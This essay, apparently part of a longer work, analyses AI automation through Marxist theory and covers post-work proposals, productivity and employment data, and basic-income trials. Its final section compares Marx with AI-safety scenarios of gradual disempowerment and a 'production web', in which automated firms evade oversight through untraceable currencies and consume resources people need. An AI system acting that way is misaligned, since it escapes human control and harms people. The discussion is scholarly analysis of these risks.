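Few of Nvidia's customers are households. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, and smaller AI clouds and other businesses for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts net income at $65.3 billion, a high margin of 56 per cent of sales. This is not a rate of profit for the AI industry, because most of the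 capital at risk belongs to Nvidia's customers.

Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. If the same proportion applies to the $840 billion, and the equipment loses value at the 30 per cent a year that Trammell and Patel cite for AI chips, one year's purchases lose about $170 billion in their first year. To make any profit, the cloud companies have to recover both that loss and the cost of electricity from the people and businesses that rent their computers.

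In this respect the build-out looks like an ordinary investment boom. Carollo and colleagues attribute it to current and expected demand for AI services, and find that both consumers and firms are adopting AI quickly, although most firms use it little or not at all. A bank that rents computing power to answer customers' questions still needs customers, so the long chain of production still ends with people, as in Kautsky's account of the shirt.

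In principle, firms could keep buying from one another without those people as long as the firms had financing. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than the cash their operations bring in. These companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, who expect to be repaid.

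In September, Van Nieuwerburgh warned that such financing exposes investors to delays, obsolete equipment and reliance on a few tenants. AI shares fell that autumn.

The fall in share prices is weak evidence that the chain has to end with people, because shares in a closed loop of firms would also fall if each firm began to doubt the next one's orders. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, but a fall doesn't show which customers' demand investors doubt.

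Share prices had fallen, but orders had not yet. On 17 November, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, and its commitments to buy from its own suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's simulation implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, with no recession. He warns that this is only one model. If its figures are right, the rest of the American economy depends much less on the build-out than the build-out does on paying customers.

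## Post-work programmes and the Marxist critique of automation claims

Some socialists welcome the prospect of an economy that needs few workers. They want to automate as much work as possible and give people an income or free services without requiring them to work. The best-known of these post-work programmes draw on Marx's 1858 notebook on machines. Shortly before ChatGPT was released, other Marxists replied that machines were not taking the jobs.

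### Four routes from machines to free time

André Gorz (1923–2007), an Austrian-born French philosopher and journalist, published *Farewell to the Working Class* in 1980. He thought automation was already reducing the work society needed. If nobody intervened, he expected a shrinking group of people to keep good jobs while everyone else had insecure ones or none. He wanted to share out the remaining work instead. In *Paths to Paradise* (1983), he suggested that each person owe society about 20,000 hours of work over a lifetime, or about ten hours a week for 40 years, and receive an income throughout. In the 1990s he dropped the work requirement and accepted an unconditional income.

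Gorz doubted that workers could ever run modern industry as their own, because no group of workers makes more than a fragment of the product. He wanted society to plan large-scale production and people to use their own tools and neighbourhood workshops for everything else.

In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams made four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. The demands support each other. People with enough to live on can turn down bad jobs, so employers have to pay more for unpleasant work or automate it. Higher wages make automation worthwhile, as in Marx's rule for buying machines. A shorter week makes labour scarcer still. The work ethic has to weaken because voters who think people must earn their income will not support the other three demands. None of the four demands concerns ownership, although Srnicek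 and Williams wanted a socialist government to carry them out.

In *PostCapitalism* (2015), the British journalist Paul Mason argued that competition should push the price of a digital file towards zero, because a file costs almost nothing to copy. Companies prevent this with copyright and monopoly, but Mason thought they could not do so for ever, since volunteers already produced goods such as Wikipedia outside the market. He expected physical goods to get cheaper too as software ran more of their production. He wanted the state to break up or take over monopolies, encourage co-operatives and pay a basic income during the transition from capitalism.

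But free copying gives people little freedom. If a novelist's books cost nothing, her readers save a few pounds, but she loses her income and still has to pay rent.

In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of Novara Media, extended the argument to energy, labour and raw materials. He expected solar power, AI, gene editing and asteroid mining to make all three abundant. He preferred free public services, such as housing, transport and health care, to a basic income. He wanted worker-owned firms to do much of the production, with support from public banks and local councils.

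### Income without ownership

A basic income does not change who owns the machines. *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation* argues that a better future for workers ultimately depends on broader changes in ownership. The economic historian Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, wants to separate income from profit as well as from work. He fears that if larger struggles fail, a basic income will amount to only "a slightly higher social wage".

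This objection is strongest against Srnicek and Williams, and gets stronger as automation advances. A cleaner with a basic income can hold out for £15 an hour instead of £12, because her employer needs the floor cleaned. Once a robot can clean it for £5, her refusal costs him nothing. The basic income therefore gives workers bargaining power during the transition, but afterwards they depend on a government that is able and willing to tax the robots' owners. That government would also have lost most of its revenue from taxes on wages.

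In *Four Futures* (2016), Peter Frase made ownership the central question about a fully automated society with abundant resources. He imagined two outcomes with the same technology. He called the result communism if everyone shared the machines and designs, and rentism if a few people owned the patents and charged everyone else to use them.

### Benanav's arithmetic

Post-work writers usually begin from the threat of mass unemployment, as Deranty and Corbin (2022) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and work*. The most cited figure comes from an Oxford study that put 47 per cent of American jobs at risk. A later study of 32 countries rated only 14 per cent of jobs as highly automatable. Horgan (2021) complains that such forecasts present whatever is technically possible as probable.

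Benanav published his essay in two parts in 2019 and expanded it into a book in 2020. He agreed that there were too few good jobs but blamed slow growth. He used a simple rule, which holds for any industry:

growth in employment = growth in output − growth in output per worker

If a country makes 3 per cent more cars each year and each car worker makes 2 per cent more, employment grows by 1 per cent. If each worker makes 4 per cent more, it falls by 1 per cent. Benanav applied the rule to French manufacturing, with these average yearly changes:

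| Period | Output | Output per worker | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | +5.9% | +5.2% | +0.7% |
| Early 21st century | +0.9% | +2.7% | −1.7% |

Factories shed workers in the second period, even though productivity grew only half as fast as before, because output growth had slowed much more. Worldwide, manufacturing output grew by 7.1 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s but by 1.6 per cent a year between the 2008 crisis and 2014.

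Benanav followed the historian Robert Brenner in blaming overcapacity. After the Second World War the United States shared its technology with Germany and Japan, whose firms then competed with American ones. More countries later built export industries. Too many manufacturers were competing for the same customers, which lowered prices and profits, so firms invested less and output grew more slowly. No other sector replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth.

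The figures for robots support him. German and Japanese firms used about 60 per cent more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than American firms. Yet in 2017 manufacturing still employed 17 per cent of workers in Germany and 15 per cent in Japan, compared with 8 per cent in the United States. Robots helped German and Japanese firms take customers from competitors abroad, so some of the jobs lost to robots may have been in other countries.

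The rule can't show that overcapacity caused the slowdown. Output and productivity affect each other. Better methods make goods cheaper, so people buy more of them. Benanav notes that this is why, before the 1970s, employment grew fastest in the industries where productivity grew fastest. Slower productivity growth could therefore be one cause of slower output growth. People may also have wanted fewer extra goods once they owned a car and a washing machine. Moraitis, another Marxist, blames productivity growth itself for the weak demand for labour.

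Benanav's own history of farming shows that technology can destroy jobs on a huge scale. In 1950 agriculture employed 47 per cent of workers in Italy and 42 per cent in Japan. Fertilisers, new crop varieties and machinery then transformed farming, and by 2010 both shares were below 5 per cent. He calls this "nitrogen capitalism" and accepts that new machines may be a secondary cause of weak demand for labour today. He expects most people without good jobs to end up in part-time or insecure work, since few can afford to stay unemployed for long.

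### Why services might resist

In *Smart Machines and Service Work* (2020), Jason E. Smith looked at where the displaced workers went and argued that much service work is hard to mechanise because it depends on face-to-face contact and on skills nobody has written down. A care worker helping a confused patient to dress has to judge his mood as well as fasten his buttons. Service workers are also often so badly paid that employers would save little by replacing them.

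Jacobin's *Automation Isn’t the Cause of Unemployment* (2023) connects this resistance with Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed that productivity usually grows more slowly in services than in industry. Suppose 50 people make shirts and 50 cut hair, all working equal hours. Each produces one shirt or one haircut an hour, and customers always want equal numbers of both. If a machine doubles what each shirt-maker produces, 33 people make shirts, 67 cut hair, and total output rises by a third. A second doubling moves another 13 people into hairdressing and raises output by only a fifth. Each further improvement in the machines adds less because a growing share of people cut hair.

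*Automation will not abolish work* (2021), a Trotskyist review in Workers' Liberty, objected that Benanav focused too much on manufacturing when most workers in rich countries are in services. It also argued that past trends in the world economy cannot show how far a new technology will spread. Both points have become more important since 2021 because language models are mainly a technology for services.

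### American productivity since 2019

Benanav and Smith wrote when productivity growth was weak, which counted against the claim that machines were rapidly replacing people. Growth has since picked up in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, that output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, then revised this to 2.4 per cent in December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent over the previous twelve years.

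That is an improvement, but it only returns productivity growth to about its average since 1947, 2.2 per cent. Benanav's rule also shows why faster productivity growth has not reduced the total amount of work. Output has grown by 2.7 per cent a year since 2019, faster than productivity, so hours worked have risen by 0.4 per cent a year.

AI probably explains little of the change. Carollo and colleagues find that the pickup mostly began before firms adopted generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small.

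Manufacturing still looks much as Benanav described it. Since 2019, American factories have increased output by 0.1 per cent a year and productivity by 0.3 per cent, while hours have fallen by 0.2 per cent. Productivity in business as a whole grew by 2.3 per cent, so it must have grown faster than that in the rest of business, which consists mostly of services. Benanav had found the opposite in France, where productivity in services grew by 0.6 per cent a year between 2001 and 2017. The American figures don't show which services improved or why, but they are evidence against treating slow productivity growth in services as a law.

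### Young workers in exposed jobs

National averages could hide an effect on people just starting work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to compare jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks with jobs in which it can do few. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Relative to its starting level, employment was therefore 19 per cent lower in the more exposed jobs than in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, this gap was 15 per cent.

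Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. It is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where they use it to help with tasks.

In January 2026, Iscenko and Millet argued that an earlier version of these findings was probably not an early effect of AI. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates discouraged hiring in the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But they do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

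*You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper based on government records, supports the general pattern. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed groups of industries and states fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

The French evidence seems to conflict with this. On 8 October 2026 the Banque de France published *Generative AI*, in which Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. They did find a sharp fall in hiring. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026 permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The difference was about 21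 percentage points for this age group but only 3.8 points for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 per cent for young people in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Suppose each group used to hire 1,000 young people a year and lose 1,000. The most exposed group would now hire 720 and lose 770, so it would shrink by only 50 a year even though 280 fewer applicants got jobs, while the least exposed group would shrink by 15 a year.

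The French and American results are compatible, because a firm can keep its total workforce steady while hiring far fewer beginners. Both studies find that the youngest workers in exposed jobs have been affected first, and neither finds the mass unemployment that post-work writers expected. But if firms continue to hire fewer beginners, total employment in these occupations could fall as older workers retire.

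### A critique from before ChatGPT

In 2019 Benanav wrote that software could translate a text or answer a question, but that a person still had to step in before the result was usable. That claim is out of date. Translators are now among the workers most exposed to AI, and Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that new models can complete longer and longer software projects.

This does not affect his explanation of the decades before 2019, since language models cannot have caused the factory closures of the 1980s. He also allowed that a technological breakthrough could come at any time and that past false alarms did not rule one out. But much of his case against future automation relied on extending the old trends, and the reviewer in Workers' Liberty was right on this point. Slow productivity growth in the 2010s is weak evidence of what employers will do with machines that did not exist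 then.

Smith's argument has held up better for some services than for others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen for young people in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and has grown for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This fits Smith's point about skills nobody has written down, but much office work is already documented.

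AI's abilities have also improved faster than firms have learned to use them. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that, in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, 67 per cent of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. Only 31 per cent of those users, or about a fifth of all firms of that size, had seen productivity gains. Firms expect larger gains over the next three years, with a moderately negative effect on employment. The critique therefore still fits the present statistics well, but it is a much weaker guide to the next decade.

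Benanav kept to his position in a 2023 *New Statesman* article, arguing that people were overstating ChatGPT's likely effect on the economy. His two-part essay *Beyond Capitalism* (2025) proposes replacing capitalism with an economy in which people decide democratically how to invest and weigh several aims, such as free time and a healthy environment, instead of maximising profit alone. The essay develops the second half of his book, which a *New Statesman* reviewer had called an extension of the automation debate rather than a critique of it.

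Srnicek later turned from paid work to housework. In *After Work* (2023), he and Helen Hester asked why washing machines and vacuum cleaners had saved so little time. One of their answers was that standards of cleanliness rose as the machines improved. They proposed shared care, better public facilities and more control over one's own time. His next book, *Silicon Empires*, is about the struggle between companies and states to control AI, a subject closer to the question of ownership that the four demands had left out.

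### Trials of income and shorter hours

Researchers have tested parts of the post-work programme on a small scale. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the largest American trial of a basic income. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A randomly chosen comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

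The first results on work, published in 2024, showed that the people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, or about 13 cents less for each dollar they received. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved, but these gains faded after the first year.

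In the German pilot, the association Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. They were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middle incomes. Researchers led by the German Institute for Economic Research compared them with about 1,580 similar people and reported in 2025 that both groups worked about 40 hours a week. The recipients saved more, were more satisfied with their lives, and were more likely to change jobs or take a course.

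The two results differ less than they seem. Only 122 people received the money in the German study, so the researchers could easily have missed a reduction of 1.3 hours. Americans with children and very low pay may also have had better reasons to cut their hours than single Germans with steady jobs. In both countries, most people kept working while they received a modest, temporary income.

The best-known trial of shorter hours took place in Britain in the second half of 2022, when 61 organisations with about 2,900 employees reduced working time for six months without cutting pay. Average hours fell from 38 to 34 a week. Employees reported less stress and burnout, and 56 of the organisations decided to continue. At the firms that reported revenue, it rose by about 1.4 per cent during the trial, though prices in Britain rose faster. The trial had no comparison group, and because the organisations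 had volunteered, they may have been the ones best able to shorten the week.

Trials like these can show how a few people behave while everyone around them still works for wages, but not what would happen to wages and prices if everyone received the payments, or whether employers would respond by automating, as Srnicek and Williams expected. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP, and the taxes needed to fund this would also change people's behaviour. Participants also knew that the payments would stop, which gave them a good reason to keep a job.

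None of the trials changed who owned anything. Donors paid for the basic incomes, and the British firms kept control of their working hours. In a society without wage labour, the money would have to come every year from whoever owned the machines. No trial has tested whether private owners would keep paying people they no longer needed to hire.

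## How the Marxian account compares with AI scenarios of decoupling

Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, have also asked whether owners and governments would keep supporting people they no longer needed. They mostly reached this question without drawing on Marx, while looking for ways people could lose control even if no single machine seized power.

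### The production web and later scenarios

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and replace their remaining staff.

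At first people benefit, because the firms sell them goods very cheaply. But the firms switch to digital currencies that governments can't track, and board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely placating them. Eventually the firms use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks keep up by automating themselves. All three end the same way because firms face the same pressure to produce more. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, no matter who is in front. Scott Alexander had already imagined an economy that drifts out of human control in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), which he said Nick Land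 had inspired.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine are more concerned with the people who control the machines. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the power of anyone who neglects them. Suppose a government spends £100,000 on a girl's education, which raises the tax she later pays by £150,000. If AI does her job for less, the government gets nothing back and needs some other reason to pay for schools.

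*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this argument to culture and the state. Firms have needed employees and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence in several areas at once, and each loss makes the others worse. For example, a company with no employees can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argued in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted.

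In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its social contract may stop working if people lose the leverage this gives them. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The warning is still notable because Amodei's company sells systems that could remove that leverage.

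### Where the accounts agree and differ

| | Marx | Production web | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives growth? | Pursuit of surplus value, under competition | Competition between automated firms | Goals of the people and states that control AI | Competition between firms and between states |
| Is human labour needed? | Yes, as the source of surplus value | Only at first | Only at first | Less and less |
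| Who buys? | Workers, owners and firms | Mostly automated firms | Companies, states and the very rich | Ordinary people less and less |
| Who owns? | Capitalists | People, who lose control | A small group of people and states | People, whose control weakens |
| Does anyone intend the result? | No | No | Owners intend to replace labour, but not to cause poverty | No |

Critch is closest to Marx on competition. His walkers resemble Marx's mill owners, who fill a role that others would take if they refused it. But Marx's firms have to make money, while Critch's firms loosely maximise production, and their real objectives are whatever training happened to leave in their software. As long as those firms still had to pay for what they used, one whose strange objective kept it producing at a loss would go bankrupt unless it had enough wealth to cover its losses.

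A group of firms can harm people even if each firm's software faithfully serves its own shareholders. This limits one objection to the production web, which is that such a firm could be just as automated and efficient as a harmful one, so competition would not favour firms that harm people. The objection holds for a single firm. But suppose 1,000 firms share a river, and each can gain £1 million by taking extra water. Taking it does £2 million of damage, spread evenly over the shareholders of all 1,000 firms. A firm's own shareholders bear only £2,000 of the damage it causes, so software that serves them faithfully will take the water. Once every firm does this, each firm's shareholders have gained £1 million and lost £2 million.

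A law that binds every firm would solve the problem, as the Factory Acts did for mill owners. Critch expects such laws to fail because automated firms will move to countries with looser rules. That is possible but not inevitable. Marx reported that the British industries under the Factory Acts grew remarkably between 1853 and 1860, even though French law still allowed a twelve-hour day.

For Drago and Laine, growth depends instead on what powerful people want, which might be security, pleasure or a colony on Mars. In Marx's terms, a billionaire who pays for a colony because he wants one is spending his money, like the farmer who sells corn to buy clothes. Such an economy could neglect most people without being an endless pursuit of profit.

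The accounts differ most over labour. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes, much as Mandel does, that capitalism could not survive almost complete automation. If so, none of the AI scenarios could last under capitalism. But Pack's economy of computers makes a profit without any labour, so the AI writers have the stronger case on this point.

The AI scenarios are weaker than the Marxian account on crises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Marxists have long studied how investment booms break down. One possible cause, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas modelled, is that layoffs leave firms with fewer customers. Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* describes this cause and considers it closer to John Maynard Keynes's worry about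 falling demand than to Marx's theory of profit. A slump like this could delay the scenarios, but firms could keep using the AI they already had.

Drago and Laine answer the question about demand much as Tugan-Baranovsky did. They expect café chains to fail while landlords and energy companies prosper, and think much of the economy could run in loops that bypass human consumers. Luxemburg asked for whose sake such an economy would produce, and they answer that the loops would serve the goals of the people in control.

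*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would lose their wages but still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and AI can invest it for them. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole must become poor. But only people who own capital would benefit, and the post says they may be a small fraction of the population. These owners would also have to hold the right assets during a rapid change and keep legal title to them.

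Nobody in Marx's account intends the overall result, but AI companies intend part of what the decoupling scenarios describe. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes OpenAI's stated aim of building a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A few prominent people go further. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and that AI researcher Richard Sutton said we "should not resist succession".

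### Being needed as a protection

The largest difference is in why an economy would disregard what people need. Marx thought ordinary capitalism already did so, with people in every role. In his example from chapter 27 of *Capital Volume One*, private property and a good market for wool were enough. He describes how the Duchess of Sutherland cleared about 15,000 people from her Scottish estates between 1814 and 1820 to make room for sheep, with British soldiers enforcing the evictions. By 1825, on Marx's figures, the land held 131,000 sheep, and the evicted families had about two acres each by the sea.

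In the AI scenarios, institutions have served people tolerably well because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI would remove that need. Butterick's position in *Extinction-level capitalism* is between this view and the Marxian account. He argues that AI working as intended would be enough to corrode democracy, because it would strengthen trends that already concentrate capital.

The clearances support both sides. They show that owners don't need AI to discard people, but also that people are in danger once an owner has a more profitable use for the land they live on.

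Marx also noticed that a state's need for soldiers protects people, because the state then has to care whether boys grow up healthy. In chapter 10 he argues that overwork was destroying the nation's strength, and that Parliament had to limit it for much the same reason that farmers had to put guano on exhausted soil. He cites a report that 716 of every 1,000 Prussian conscripts were unfit to serve, and that Berlin fell 156 recruits short in 1858.

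Marx also thought that even unemployed people were useful to employers, because competition from them held down wages. They would not be useful in this way in a fully automated economy, because no one would earn wages.

Marx thought that employers' need for workers by itself protected little beyond the supply of labour-power. Workers had to organise to gain anything more. But a strike works only when the employer needs the strikers, so the Marxist account of how workers win reforms depends on the same leverage that the AI writers expect people to lose. I think Marxists should therefore take the AI scenarios more seriously than many do.

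The AI writers tend to exaggerate how much people's protection depends on being useful. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom work or could fight. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to grow old. This is evidence that political rights can protect people who have no economic leverage, though only in societies where most other adults still have some.

### States that live on AI revenue

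Marx and Engels described the modern state in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) as a committee for managing the common affairs of the capitalist class. Engels later called it the ideal collective capitalist, meaning that it protected the conditions all capitalists relied on, sometimes against the wishes of particular ones. The Factory Acts fit this description because mills that wore out their workers damaged a labour supply they all shared.

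The sociologist Fred Block explained in 1977 how a state could favour owners without taking orders from them. Officials need investment because it brings in tax revenue and keeps voters employed, so they try not to alarm owners, who invest less when they lose confidence. Reforms come when pressure from below is strong enough to outweigh that concern. Under full automation, owners could still refuse to invest, but workers could no longer strike. Block's account therefore leads to the same forecast as the AI scenarios, since the state would have less reason than ever to listen to anyone but owners.

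Drago and Laine base their forecast on states that depend on oil or minerals. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets become more like those of resource states as AI companies grow, which makes their forecast easier to check than most.

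The evidence from such states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. *Position* (2026), which makes the same comparison between AI and oil, wrongly says that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

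A state that does not need its citizens' taxes may still look after them. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. This is their strongest point, because rulers without that fear would lose the motive Oman's rulers had, and could treat their citizens as Equatorial Guinea's have. It applies less to Norway, whose citizens did not have to threaten revolt.

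Soldiers and officials have also limited rulers by refusing to obey. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd mutinied rather than keep firing on demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within days. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire* (1852), Marx described a French state that seemed to have made itself independent of society under Louis-Napoleon, but it still needed half a million officials and as many soldiers. A government that automated their work would no longer depend on their obedience.

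The comparison with oil fails in one respect. The Belfer Center calls a state's income a rent if it comes from abroad, takes little work to earn and goes mainly to the government. Tax on a country's own AI companies comes from inside the country, and the companies receive the income first. A king who owns the oil wells can ignore his subjects, but a government that depends on taxes from three AI companies would have to please those companies, making it more like Block's state than like Saudi Arabia.

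This also creates a problem for *Position*'s remedy, a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The tax could pay for schools and incomes, but it would also make the government depend on AI use for revenue. *Position* argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reasons to. Passing it early could help if voters used the money to build institutions that would last after voters lost their economic leverage, much as Norway built its institutions before it found oil.

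### Who would enforce contracts

All these scenarios involve firms that trade, so someone has to enforce their agreements. In chapter 2 of *Capital Volume One*, Marx remarks that commodities "cannot go to market and make exchanges of their own account". They need owners who recognise each other's property and agree to a contract. The Soviet jurist Evgeny Pashukanis built a theory of law on this remark in 1924. He argued that trade between formally equal owners requires a public power independent of them all, because traders could not rely on a court that belonged to one of the others.

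Suppose an automated steelworks buys ore from an automated mine. A program could hold the payment until delivery, so the steelworks wouldn't have to lose its money if the ore never arrived. But someone would still have to establish whether it had arrived, and the program couldn't stop a third firm from seizing the mine.

If a human government settles such disputes, the economy has not fully escaped human control. The government can refuse to protect firms that break its rules, as long as the firms can't protect themselves. Most Marxists would doubt that a state so dependent on those firms would ever use this power.

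If the firms defend themselves instead, whoever commands the machines that guard the mine effectively owns it. In one version of Critch's story, governments find they could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. The story explains why a government might not intervene, but not what keeps the firms from robbing one another. They might keep the peace because each expects to trade again, or one might conquer the rest, which would end the competition that drives the story.

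### Marxists and AI safety writers on each other

Many writers on the left think that talk of an AI takeover hides the harm capitalism already does. In *'AI' and the quest to redefine workers' autonomy*, Horning (2023) argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" makes technology seem to develop for its own reasons, and that asking what AI wants shifts this present harm to an imaginary future. Daniel Morley makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence: doomsday for humanity, or for capitalism?* (2025). He disputes claims that AI is conscious or superhuman and says that machines already enslave people under capitalism.

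In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer argue that fears about AI are really about capitalism, which people have reimagined as an intelligent agent. They write that when machines are capital, the will in them is capital's drive for profit, and that this will is "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's". In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review of the book in the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, Villarreal (2025) finds merit in it but complains that its reliance on familiar academic theory hinders a broader discussion.

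The fear could be justified even if these critics are right about where it comes from. Someone who learned to fear machines from a bad employer could still be right that the machines are dangerous. A takeover also does not require AI to be conscious, because the firms in the production web only have to keep making profitable deals.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the subject for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, gave a shorter reply in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism, and the x-risk*. When friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, he finds it "not exactly reassuring". If a system made up of human beings already pursues profit at their expense, machines that can outthink people are a further reason to worry.

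His 2026 book, *Obsolete* (OR Books), combines the two traditions. It describes the effort to replace labour as an "inequality engine", built by appropriating humanity's collective work. This is close to Marx's complaint in the Fragment that capital takes science free of charge. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Jacobin's review of the book, opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give hard problems to Claude. Claude usually solves them within minutes, and he feels he has become interchangeable.

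Other writers on the left had already been arguing about whether their own side was ignoring AI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accused the left of refusing to engage seriously with it. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy agreed that the left could lose the political battle, but thought progressives could still set the terms of the debate if they told a consistent story.

Within AI safety, one reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerous enough to kill everyone, so job losses were the wrong thing to worry about. That follows only if developers cannot control such systems. If they can, who owns the systems becomes more important.

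In a 2014 review of a short book by the philosopher Peter Singer, Alexander complained that Marx refused on principle to plan how a communist society would work. The complaint is fair, and it points to a difference in remedies. Critch treats the production web as a problem of designing rules under which firms compete less and co-operate more. Marxists usually want to change who owns the firms, but that would not be enough if the new owners still had to compete. Workers who owned one of the 1,000 firms on the river would have the same reason to take the extra water.
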